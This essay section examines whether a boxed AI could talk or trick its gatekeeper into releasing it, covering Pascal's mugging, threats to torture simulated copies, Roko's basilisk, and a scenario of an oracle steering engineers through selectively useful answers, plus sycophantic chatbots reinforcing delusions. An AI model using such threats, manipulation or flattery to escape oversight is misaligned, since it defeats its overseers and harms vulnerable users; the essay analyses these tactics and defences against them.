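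The gatekeeper's task is also unlike the real one. She knows that nothing dangerous will happen if she types the words. She may lose only $10 and some pride, and she may be curious about how it feels to be persuaded. Someone who gives in under these conditions might hold firm if she believed that millions of lives depended on her. One reader of Datawitch's account compared the game to prisons, where inmates can talk to their guards every day and very rarely get out. Like the people who play the AI, prisoners are not superintelligent, but their guards, unlike the gatekeepers, could lose their jobs.

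Real stakes would not only give people reasons to refuse, though. In the game, the dying patients and the cure are as imaginary as the catastrophe. A real gatekeeper might have actual patients to think about, and her reasons for releasing the system would become more serious along with her reasons for keeping it confined. Betting money on the game doesn't reproduce this conflict, because a gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake gains only a reason to say no, even if she has become convinced that, in the story, she ought to say yes. Games with large bets may therefore make people look more resistant than they would be in reality, just as games with small bets may make them look less so.

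Nobody can calculate how far these two differences offset each other, so the games can't provide even a rough probability that a real gatekeeper would release a real system. Yudkowsky's stated aim was only to show that people are wrong to conclude that nothing could persuade them just because they can't imagine what would. One honest loss by a gatekeeper who was certain of winning is enough to show that such certainty can be mistaken, and there have been several if the reports are truthful. Other confident gatekeepers won, which shows that a human playing the AI has no reliable way of getting out.

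The rules also leave out precautions such as requiring a second person's approval, because the gatekeeper in the game decides alone and can't consult anybody. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI has to persuade a committee, but said that anyone who wanted to try it would have to run it without him.

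## Could an argument exploit a reader who reasons well?

Because most AI-box games are secret, nobody outside them knows whether the winners found a good argument or just wore their opponents down. But writers have published several arguments that a boxed system might use. If these work at all, they work on people who follow reasons carefully and act on the result, so a gatekeeper who disregards their arithmetic is in little danger from them.

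### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that another possible god might punish the same bet, so the infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal’s Mugging*, looked for a finite version of the argument that this reply would not answer. He imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

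That number is too large to write out. In the same notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. But the number takes only a few symbols to specify. One standard way of assigning probabilities, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. Under this rule, the stranger can add unimaginably many victims to his story while hardly lengthening its description, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

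Yudkowsky expected people to laugh at the stranger, and wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI built to multiply probabilities by stakes, which would not react that way unless somebody had programmed it to.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a much larger repayment tomorrow. Pascal sensibly resists at first. He gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of repaying ten times the money, and when the offer rises to 2,000 times, he answers that so large a repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, which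 makes the expected gain 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over.

His mistake, if he makes one, is to state a probability and then let the mugger choose the prize. A boxed system could exploit its gatekeeper in the same way. Suppose the pump team's oracle promises that, once connected to the network, it will save 10^15 lives over the coming ages, and the head of the team gives this one chance in a trillion. The expected gain is 10^15 × 10^-12, or 1,000 lives. If she also thinks that connecting it carries a one in a hundred chance of killing 10,000 people, the expected loss is only 100 lives, so if she decides by expected value, she will connect it. Lowering her estimate to one in 10^18 doesn't help, because the oracle can just raise its promise to 10^21 lives.

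But she has left out the harm the oracle could do. A system able to save 10^15 future people could probably also prevent them from ever living. If she gives that disaster one chance in a million, the expected loss from releasing the oracle is a billion lives. This makes the mugging weaker against a gatekeeper than against Pascal, who has no particular reason to connect losing his wallet with a catastrophe. But her decision would still depend on guesses about remote possibilities, and the oracle could try to change those guesses.

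One way to resist such an argument is to deny that value can grow without limit. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility function, the measure of how good he considers each outcome, is unbounded. Suppose the head of the team instead holds that no outcome can be worth more than a billion times as much as saving one life. Then a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting whatever the oracle promises is worth at most a thousandth of a life.

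This protection has serious drawbacks. If the ceiling is a billion lives and value rises in step with the number of lives until then, she has no reason to prefer saving all eight billion people now alive to saving one billion of them. A smoother curve would soften this, but the value of each additional life would still have to fall towards zero. If she sets the ceiling above a trillion lives to avoid this, the oracle's original offer is again worth more than one life. Even a ceiling of a billion doesn't fully protect her, because a promise that she gives a one-in-a-million chance of being true could still be worth 1,000 lives.

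The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability as the promised stakes rise, a rule known as a leverage penalty. If 10^15 people ever live, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that any given person can is something like one in 10^15. The expected gain is then about one life, even if the oracle promises 10^21 lives. The rule gives a general reason for what Pascal said about the 2,000-fold repayment.

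In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how a person following this rule would respond to evidence. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)). When she refuses, he tears open the sky. She still has to refuse, because she started with odds of a googolplex to one against his claim, and nothing she could see in a lifetime would be strong enough evidence to overcome them. She would also have to reject well-tested physics if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

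He describes a partial repair. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely to appear when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that N lives are at stake from 1/N to a billion/N, and the expected gain from one life to a billion. She now pays, but her decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning might be too clever, and he called the general problem open. The problem is much less severe for the oracle's 10^15 lives, because overcoming odds of 10^15 to one takes only about 50 bits of evidence, the information in 50 coin tosses. But an oracle's promise provides very little of that evidence, since a dishonest oracle could make the same promise.

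Another possible rule is to ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) defends a version of this rule and admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also has to be applied carefully to repeated risks, since a person who ignores every one-in-a-million danger is likely to be harmed if she faces a million of them. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* favors being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that someone with this attitude would still take some long-shot gambles.

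The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why a rule without drawbacks is hard to find. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, and will always accept a 1% cut in her chance of success if she could then save ten times as many lives. Each trade looks reasonable. After 2,750 of them, she has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an enormous number of people. If her preferences are consistent, she must prefer this to saving one life for certain. To avoid that conclusion, she has to refuse a trade that offers a huge gain for a tiny extra risk, or give up consistency.

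Pascal's mugging exposes a real difficulty in the theory of rational choice, but nobody has to hand over a wallet because the theory has an unsolved problem. A gatekeeper can also doubt her own calculations. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This advice is even better when the calculation comes from a cleverer party that wants something. The chance that the head of the team has overlooked an error in the oracle's reasoning is far greater than one in a trillion.

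None of this justifies dismissing every argument with high stakes. Yudkowsky complained that people had begun to use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal that made them feel mugged, even when the probability wasn't low. Plausible premises can also lead to the same kind of trap. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a man in a pub who asks for a pint of beer, arguing from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. An oracle that has already repaired hundreds of pumps could make promises whose chance of being kept is far higher than one in a trillion. Its gatekeeper would then have to weigh a large benefit against a large risk, which is an ordinary but difficult decision.

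### Simulation threats

A system could also try to make its reader doubt where she is. In a 2010 story, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, described a boxed AI that has failed to win its release. It threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of its gatekeeper, each with exactly her experiences of the past five minutes. If a copy refuses to let it out, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand years of the copy's own time. It then asks the gatekeeper how certain she is that she is outside the box.

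The philosopher Adam Elga had already worked out the reasoning behind such a threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same words, and that it will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

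Elga uses a coin toss to argue that the two possibilities deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. While a man, Al, is asleep, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes, his credence in heads should still be 10%. It should also be 10% on the assumption that he is Al, since the toss didn't affect the duplication. Elga also claims, controversially, that it should stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. All three conditions hold only if his credence is 5% in heads and being Al, 5% in heads and being the duplicate, and 45% in each of the two matching possibilities for tails. He should therefore give himself a 50% chance of being the duplicate.

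With N copies and one original, N + 1 people are in the same state of mind. If the reader gives equal credence to being each of them, her credence that she is a copy is N/(N + 1). This is one half with one copy and 99.9999% with a million.

This formula assumes that the copies exist, that they are conscious, that their experiences match hers exactly, and that equal division is the right response. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects equal division, partly because he thinks such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who draws a card from a full pack knows the odds, but someone who has no idea whether she is a copy may have no odds to work with. Even a reader who accepts the formula has a reason to give in only if the system would carry out its threat and her fear for herself outweighs the harm she expects it to do to everyone else once it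 is free.

Elga removes one of the doubts by stipulating that Dr. Evil knows the Philosophy Defense Force never sends false or misleading messages. A gatekeeper doesn't know this about a boxed AI. If she thinks there is a one in a million chance that the AI has made a million copies of her, and divides that chance equally among the copies and the original, her credence that she is a copy is just under one in a million.

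Some philosophers, however, think that a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of people it places in one's own situation. On that view, the million copies offset the one-in-a-million probability, and her credence that she is a copy rises to a half. The system could raise her credence further by claiming more copies, just as Pascal's mugger raises his offer.

She can answer this with what she knows about the hardware. To torture a million copies of her for a thousand years each, the AI would have to simulate a billion years of human experience. If she takes ten minutes to reach the off switch, it would have to run the equivalent of more than 50 trillion human minds at normal speed. The copies must also share her memories, and the system may know her only from a few pages of typed conversation. The people who built the box can probably rule this out for an ordinary computer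 in a locked room, though they might be less sure about a large data centre that held detailed records of their lives.

The gatekeeper can also doubt the threat because, once she has refused, torturing the copies would take a great deal of computation and gain the system nothing. Since she can't see inside it, the system doesn't need to make the copies and can just claim that it has. Armstrong asked readers to consider a variant in which they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, which would remove this doubt. But a gatekeeper who believed the threat would also know that the system was willing to torture millions of people to get what it wanted. If she is the original, letting it out would put her and everyone else in its power.

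Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion because it meant the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. His opponents could have responded with thousands of their own, and he could then have created millions.

### Roko's basilisk

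In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied similar ideas to a machine that did not exist yet. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he was arguing against the plan to build a superintelligent AI that would act on humanity's considered values. The earlier such an AI existed, the more harm it could prevent, so Roko suggested that it might commit itself to punishing people who had known about the dangers facing humanity but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. It would particularly target people who had thought the argument through, since they could best predict what it would do. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

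A punishment in the future cannot cause a donation in the past. Roko tried to get around this problem with Yudkowsky's theory of how agents who can predict each other should choose. Suppose Alice lives before Bob but has read the complete program that will run him, and knows that he will treat her well only if she leaves him money. His threat can influence her before he exists. But if Bob considers only what his actions will cause, he won't punish her afterwards, and she can see this in his program too. On Yudkowsky's theory, Bob might also consider that Alice's choice depended on her accurate prediction of his, which would give him a reason to follow through.

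Most LessWrong users who discussed the argument rejected it, and *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that accounts of the affair often leave this out. The AI would waste resources by punishing people for decisions it could no longer change. It would do better still if people believed the threat and it never followed through. Alice's position also requires accurate knowledge of Bob's reasoning, and no living person has such knowledge of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, could set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He also thought it obvious that an AI guided by human values would not torture people for having heard an idea.

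Yudkowsky had reacted very differently in 2010. He called Roko an idiot in capital letters, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. His comment said the post might give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version. He had feared that some variant might avoid the objections, and he saw no reason to leave the post up, since reading about the idea could do nobody any good. This fits his original comment fairly well, because even then he doubted that anyone knew enough about such an AI to be in danger. But many outsiders understandably took the capital letters and the ban as signs that he believed the threat.

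The ban also made the idea famous. People curious about what LessWrong had forbidden found it on other websites, where the objections were often missing. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The name comes from the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had used the word in a 1988 science fiction story for an image that erases the mind of anyone who sees it.

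Fear of an idea is poor evidence that the idea is dangerous in the way people fear. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the possibility of punishment. If so, the idea did some harm, as a ghost story might, without any future AI punishing anyone. A boxed system's message could frighten its readers in the same way even if its reasoning were worthless. The people in charge would then have to look after a frightened colleague without treating the fear as evidence for the argument. A dramatic ban might also convince others that the message contained something real.

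### Deciding in advance

Simulation threats and Roko's basilisk both rely on the chance that the target will give in. A threat is worth making only if it has a reasonable chance of changing what somebody does. Suppose a blackmailer gains 10 if his target complies, and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if she doesn't. If she complies half the time, he gains 4.5 on average. If she never complies, he loses 1 every time he threatens her and follows through. A gatekeeper can therefore protect herself with a precommitment, a binding decision made in advance, to shut the system down whenever it threatens her. The system has to know about this rule and believe it, or it may threaten her anyway. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation*, a magazine version of Armstrong's story with a trillion simulated minds, also recommends a policy of ignoring blackmail.

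The blackmailer can also make commitments. He might resolve to carry out every threat no matter how his victims respond, and hope that they learn of this before they settle on their own policy. Yudkowsky suggests a response that removes the advantage of moving first. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. If one insists on $6, the other should agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so the greedy player would have done better to ask for half. This works when both sides can estimate a fair share. Nobody has yet proved in general how a rational agent can be immune to blackmail while remaining open to honest bargains.

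Ignoring threats doesn't stop every mugger either. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out that it works against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people, but not against Bostrom's, who offers a reward. Threats and offers can also be hard to tell apart. The pump oracle might say that it will supply a repair only in exchange for a network connection. That is a threat if the engineers were entitled to expect the repair anyway, and an offer otherwise. The head of the team doesn't have to settle which it is if she has already decided not to treat anything the oracle writes as a reason to connect it.

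The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has defended a wider form of refusal, which he calls epistemic learned helplessness. In psychology, learned helplessness is when an animal that could not escape electric shocks stops trying to, even once it can. Alexander describes reading unorthodox books on ancient history and finding them completely convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that in such subjects, being convinced by an argument was almost no evidence that it was right, and that he should stay with the conventional view even when he could not say what was wrong with an argument against it.

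It can be sound reasoning to discount an argument that you can't fault. Suppose the head of the team gives a surprising claim a 10% chance of being true. When her colleagues argue for such claims, they convince her 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If she finds one of their arguments convincing, her estimate should rise to 47%. But if an oracle can convince her 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, her estimate should stay at 10% even when she can't fault its argument. The better the oracle is at arguing for falsehoods, the less its arguments should move her.

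But a reader who ignores all strong arguments also ignores the true ones. Suppose the oracle argues that two settings, each harmless alone, will together stop the pumps next Tuesday. Nobody on the team can find a fault in the argument, but nobody quite believes it either. If it is right and the engineers dismiss it as clever talk, patients will suffer. For this reason, Alexander limits his own policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He trusts his judgement in other fields.

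In the pump case, the engineers can enter the two settings on a spare pump and see what happens, and then it no longer matters how persuasive the oracle was. They need the stricter rule for claims that they can't test and that lead to something irreversible, above all the oracle's release. The rule will sometimes harm them seriously, because a benign oracle might have a true and urgent reason to be free and no way to prove it. The rule also has to cover arguments against the rule, or the oracle will start with those. If the rule is a mistake, the engineers will have to learn that from a source other than the oracle.

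## Can text harm a reader without convincing them?

A rule against acting on the oracle's arguments may stop it from persuading the engineers, but they still have to read what it writes. If some text could injure people just by being read, resolving not to act on its arguments would not protect them.

Science-fiction writers have imagined such harm for decades. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image kills people by crashing their brains, as bad input crashes a computer. Langford told the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed that he had been wondering about images that "the human optical software can't process". In Christopher Cherniak's earlier story "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), the harm comes from information instead of an image. Cherniak's riddle puts people into a coma. The SF Encyclopedia notes that nobody can separate the riddle from the data around it,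 because identifying it is always fatal.

Something on a screen can trigger a seizure, which looks a little like a crash of the brain, but the best-documented trigger is light rather than language.

### Flashing lights and altered pictures

In December 1997, an episode of the Pokémon cartoon on Japanese television flashed red and blue light about 12 times a second. The flashing lasted four seconds according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, and six according to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. Most of the people who went to hospital had no warning, since 76% of the cases were first seizures.

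*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that people with photosensitive epilepsy have unusually excitable brains, and that they have a seizure only if light stimulates a critical number of neurons in the visual cortex. An often-quoted estimate is that about one person in 4,000 has the condition. A larger group, somewhere between 0.3% and 8% of people, shows an abnormal brain response to flashing light. Some of them never encounter a light that triggers a seizure, so they and their doctors would consider them healthy.

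*Reflex Epilepsy*, a review of seizures that have specific triggers, reports that about 10% of patients with television-induced seizures feel a compulsive attraction to the screen and move towards it before the seizure. Sitting less than a metre from the screen makes a seizure more likely.

To prevent seizures triggered by television, Britain and Japan developed guidelines that restrict flashes faster than three a second and flashing areas larger than a quarter of the screen, and the rules later spread worldwide. Such seizures became less common in Japan afterwards. Broadcasters could check for the danger without understanding the story, because it lay in a few physical properties of the picture.

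An oracle could exploit this weakness only if it controlled the picture. If it could set the colour and brightness of every point on the screen, it could produce the same flashes without being very intelligent, since a team of animators produced them by accident. But the pump team's oracle only sends characters, which the display draws as steady letters, so even a description of flashing lights would excite the visual cortex no more than a novel does.

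Research on fooling machines has found a subtler visual effect. An attacker who can examine an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, can calculate tiny changes to a photograph that will make the program mislabel it. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that the changes caused people to make mistakes too. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the copy that would push a machine towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no point in the picture had changed by more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

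This influence is real and people don't notice it, but it depends on features of pictures that text lacks. A photograph of a million pixels contains three million colour values, and every one can shift slightly without anyone seeing it. The smallest possible change to a sentence of a hundred letters is to swap one letter for another, which the reader can see. The effect was also slight. People in the experiment had to pick one of two pictures, so a small lean was enough to affect the totals. It didn't make anyone believe that a vase was a cat, and it didn't make anyone ill.

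### Reading as a trigger

In reading epilepsy, a rare condition, reading plain text causes seizures, which often begin with twitches of the face or jaw or with trouble speaking. Difficult or emotional passages trigger them more easily, according to *Reflex Epilepsy*. Kyper, Chorny and Tatum (2026), in *Occipital lobe epilepsy presenting as content‐specific reading‐induced seizures*, describe a 19-year-old woman with no known risk factors who had three convulsive seizures within a year. Reading triggered each of them, and only particular content had this effect.

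A much older case has some of the same features. In *A Case of Epilepsy*, Gluck told Houston doctors in 1894 about a young man who had been reading an exciting dime novel in a barn tower. His tongue went numb and his jaw stiffened, but he kept reading until everything went black and he fell unconscious. He spent seven weeks in bed. A year and a half later he took up reading again, and in 1891 he had a second attack. Gluck could not record the electrical activity of his patient's brain, so nobody can now tell how much the novel contributed and how much was due to an illness that would have appeared anyway.

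These patients' cases are closer to the fictional riddle than those of the cartoon's viewers, because text triggered their seizures. Bostrom would count such text as a neuropsychological hazard. But the danger depends on an unusual brain, so most people could presumably read the same pages without trouble. To exploit reading epilepsy, an oracle would need a reader who has it and would have to discover what triggers her seizures. Even then it would gain little, because a seizure usually ends by itself within minutes, and seeing a colleague collapse while reading the oracle's answer would make the rest of the team more cautious.

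### Sentences chosen by a machine

In the seizure cases, nobody was searching for a harmful stimulus. An AI system could search for one deliberately, and two experiments give some idea of how well that might work.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in the language network, a group of brain areas, mostly on the left side, that responds to spoken and written language. Five people read 1,000 varied sentences in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. The researchers then trained a program to predict the strength of each response from the way an early language model, GPT-2 XL, represented the sentence. They used the program to search a very large collection of text for 250 sentences that should produce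 a strong response and 250 that should produce a weak one, then showed these to three new people.

The predictions were good. The first group of sentences produced a response about 86% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the second group produced one nearly 98% weaker. Three readers are too few to show much about how people differ. But the program had learned from five other people and still worked on these three, so a system may not need a scan of a particular reader's brain.

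An 86% stronger response means that the language network is working harder, but it doesn't measure harm to the reader. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), a review of research on language in brains and machines, the response depends mainly on surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are, and on how well-formed the sentence is. Odd sentences, such as those in a badly translated manual, make the network work harder than plain ones.

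Later work has mostly gone in other directions. In one study described in the same review, researchers looked for language-selective units in 18 language models and found that disabling them damaged the models' language far more than disabling random units. Others have used brain recordings to improve speech models. The review also warns that "the language network is not the whole mind". To make a reader ill, a text would have to disturb her sleep, mood or sense of what is real, and the disturbance would have to continue after she stopped reading.

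A search like Tuckute's also needs data on how sentences affect people. Her team began with thousands of brain responses and used them to train a program to recognize strong ones. To find harmful sentences, a system would need a comparable record of which sentences had harmed people, or a model of the brain good enough to replace that record. The pump team's oracle receives only what the engineers type. It may detect that one of them has become curt or started making spelling mistakes, but it could infer very little about the cause from that.

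### Steering people with rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan influenced people without giving them any argument to consider. They recorded volunteers playing simple computer games and trained a neural network to imitate their play. A second program, the adversary, practised against this network until it could steer it. The adversary then played against real people recruited online.

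In one game, the player chose repeatedly between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. The adversary decided when each option would give one, but had to assign both the same number of rewards over 100 rounds. It got people to choose its target option about 70% of the time, while a player with no preference would choose it half the time. The adversary placed the target's rewards in rounds when they would encourage the player to choose it, and the other option's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that option.

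Another game required people to press a button when they saw one symbol but not when they saw another. The adversary changed only the order of the symbols, which increased errors by almost a quarter. In a third game, people invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. One version learned to keep as much as it could, and another learned to make the final shares as equal as possible.

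Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein later held a competition using a similar choice between two options. Researchers submitted reward schedules meant to steer the players, and the most successful approach relied on a mathematical model of how people learn instead of rules of thumb from psychology. So the first result was probably not a fluke of one laboratory's program.

Steering someone towards a button is very different from harming her. The stakes were small, and the players had little reason to care which button they chose. The adversary also controlled every reward, and the players had no other information about which button was better. Someone who knew that one button would hurt a patient would presumably not press it 70% of the time because it had earned her a few cents.

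But a boxed system does control one kind of reward, the usefulness of its answers. Suppose the pump oracle gives excellent answers when the engineers describe the hospital network to it and mediocre ones when they don't. After a few months they may be telling it a great deal about the network, even though it never asked. Nobody has shown that a language model can do this to a team of professionals. Still, it is a more realistic extension of the experiment than a sentence that stops the heart, and refusing to listen to arguments would not prevent it.

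### Delusions and long conversations

People use chatbots for much longer than any of these experiments lasted, and some developers have trained their systems partly on users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI partly blamed its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with and praise the user. It arose from a search for answers that people liked, without anyone wanting to harm users.

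In 2025 and 2026, newspapers and doctors began to describe people who had become delusional during long exchanges with chatbots. Many called this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI psychosis" is a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis.

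*You're Not Crazy* describes one of the clearest cases. After long sessions with a chatbot, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the idea and told her she wasn't crazy. It may not have been the only cause, because she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis.

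Such cases only partly answer whether text can do harm without convincing anybody. A delusion is a belief, so in one sense the chatbot did convince her. But it did so by agreeing with something she already hoped was true, whereas the AI player has to win over a gatekeeper against the gatekeeper's judgement. Psychosis also involves more than a mistaken opinion. The patient may stop sleeping, talk without pause or become terrified, and correcting the belief may not make her well.

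The best counts of cases come from hospital records. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of these patients, about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

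A Danish team found something similar when it searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and misspellings of them. Chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, about one in 4,900 of all the patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six. Another 32 seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to ease loneliness or learn about their illness. Even so, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

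Neither figure is a true rate. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so both counts leave out patients whom nobody asked. Some patients in the records may never have used a chatbot. On the other hand, the researchers counted cases in which a chatbot seemed to be involved, whether or not it had made the patient ill.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers users rather than patients. It estimates that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that these signs appeared in 0.01% of messages. An estimated 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

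These numbers don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a million ordinary people would include more than 3,000 with that illness alone. Some of them would write to a chatbot about their delusions even if it had no effect on them. People in despair may also confide in a chatbot because it is available at night, and it might help some of them find a doctor.

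OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, as tests for rare diseases do. If a disease affects 100 people in a million, a test that catches all of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand will flag about 1,100 people, of whom only 9% are ill. OpenAI doesn't give enough information to work out what share of the cases in its own estimates are real.

### Cause or symptom?

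*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a further 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but whose records didn't show that they had talked to one. People with psychosis have long had delusions about whatever technology was in the news, including radio and television. A patient who believes that a chatbot is sending him messages may therefore be ill for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

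But 61% of patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. This may be because people are most open to influence when the illness is starting. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says people at that stage are confused by new experiences and "hungry for answers". Another possibility is that first episodes are more common among young people, who also use chatbots more.

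The researchers judged that in 64% of the 28 cases the chatbot had mainly worsened existing symptoms. In 21% it was the object of the patient's delusions, and it only rarely seemed to have started the illness. The researchers made these judgements afterwards from doctors' notes, using a rating system that nobody has validated clinically. The sample was small, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

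The timing may also point to an effect of the model. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the whole period. However, ChatGPT gained many users during those years, and doctors who had read about AI psychosis became more likely to ask about it. Either change would have produced more recorded cases without any change in the model.

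Illness can also come first and lead to heavier chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that he was receiving coded messages online. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and gave him medication, but he improved only slightly. He then began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot had confirmed. The doctors considered the chatbot one of several influences, not the main cause. The report also notes that chatbots may give advice that conflicts with the doctors'.

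Chatbots can give replies that a psychiatrist would not want a psychotic patient to read. The Washington Times (2026) describes a test in which psychiatrists wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make to ChatGPT, and compared the replies with those to 79 ordinary statements. All three versions of ChatGPT did badly. In Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, the researchers call the rate of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies unacceptable in a clinical setting. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that the free version, which most people used, did worse than GPT-5.

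OpenAI's own tests were more encouraging. Clinicians compared replies from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, and found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the newer model. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated replies about mental health, suicide or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Both sets of tests assessed chatbots' replies without measuring their effects on readers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

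*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is the right standard of proof, but it would be odd to conclude that agreeing with a frightened person's delusions every night has no effect on them. The records fit better with chatbots worsening an existing illness than with chatbots making healthy people psychotic. Some psychiatrists doubt that the problem is common. John Torous, who treats patients in Boston, says in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he expected a wave of cases after reading the news, but it never came.

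The conversations themselves would provide better evidence. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories. Because the logs are dated, researchers could see whether the first signs of illness came before or after heavy use began. They could also check whether patients got worse more often after a chatbot agreed with them than after it did not.

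### The lawsuits

American courts now face some of the same questions. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar case in June, which the Florida Attorney General's Office describes as the first by any state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

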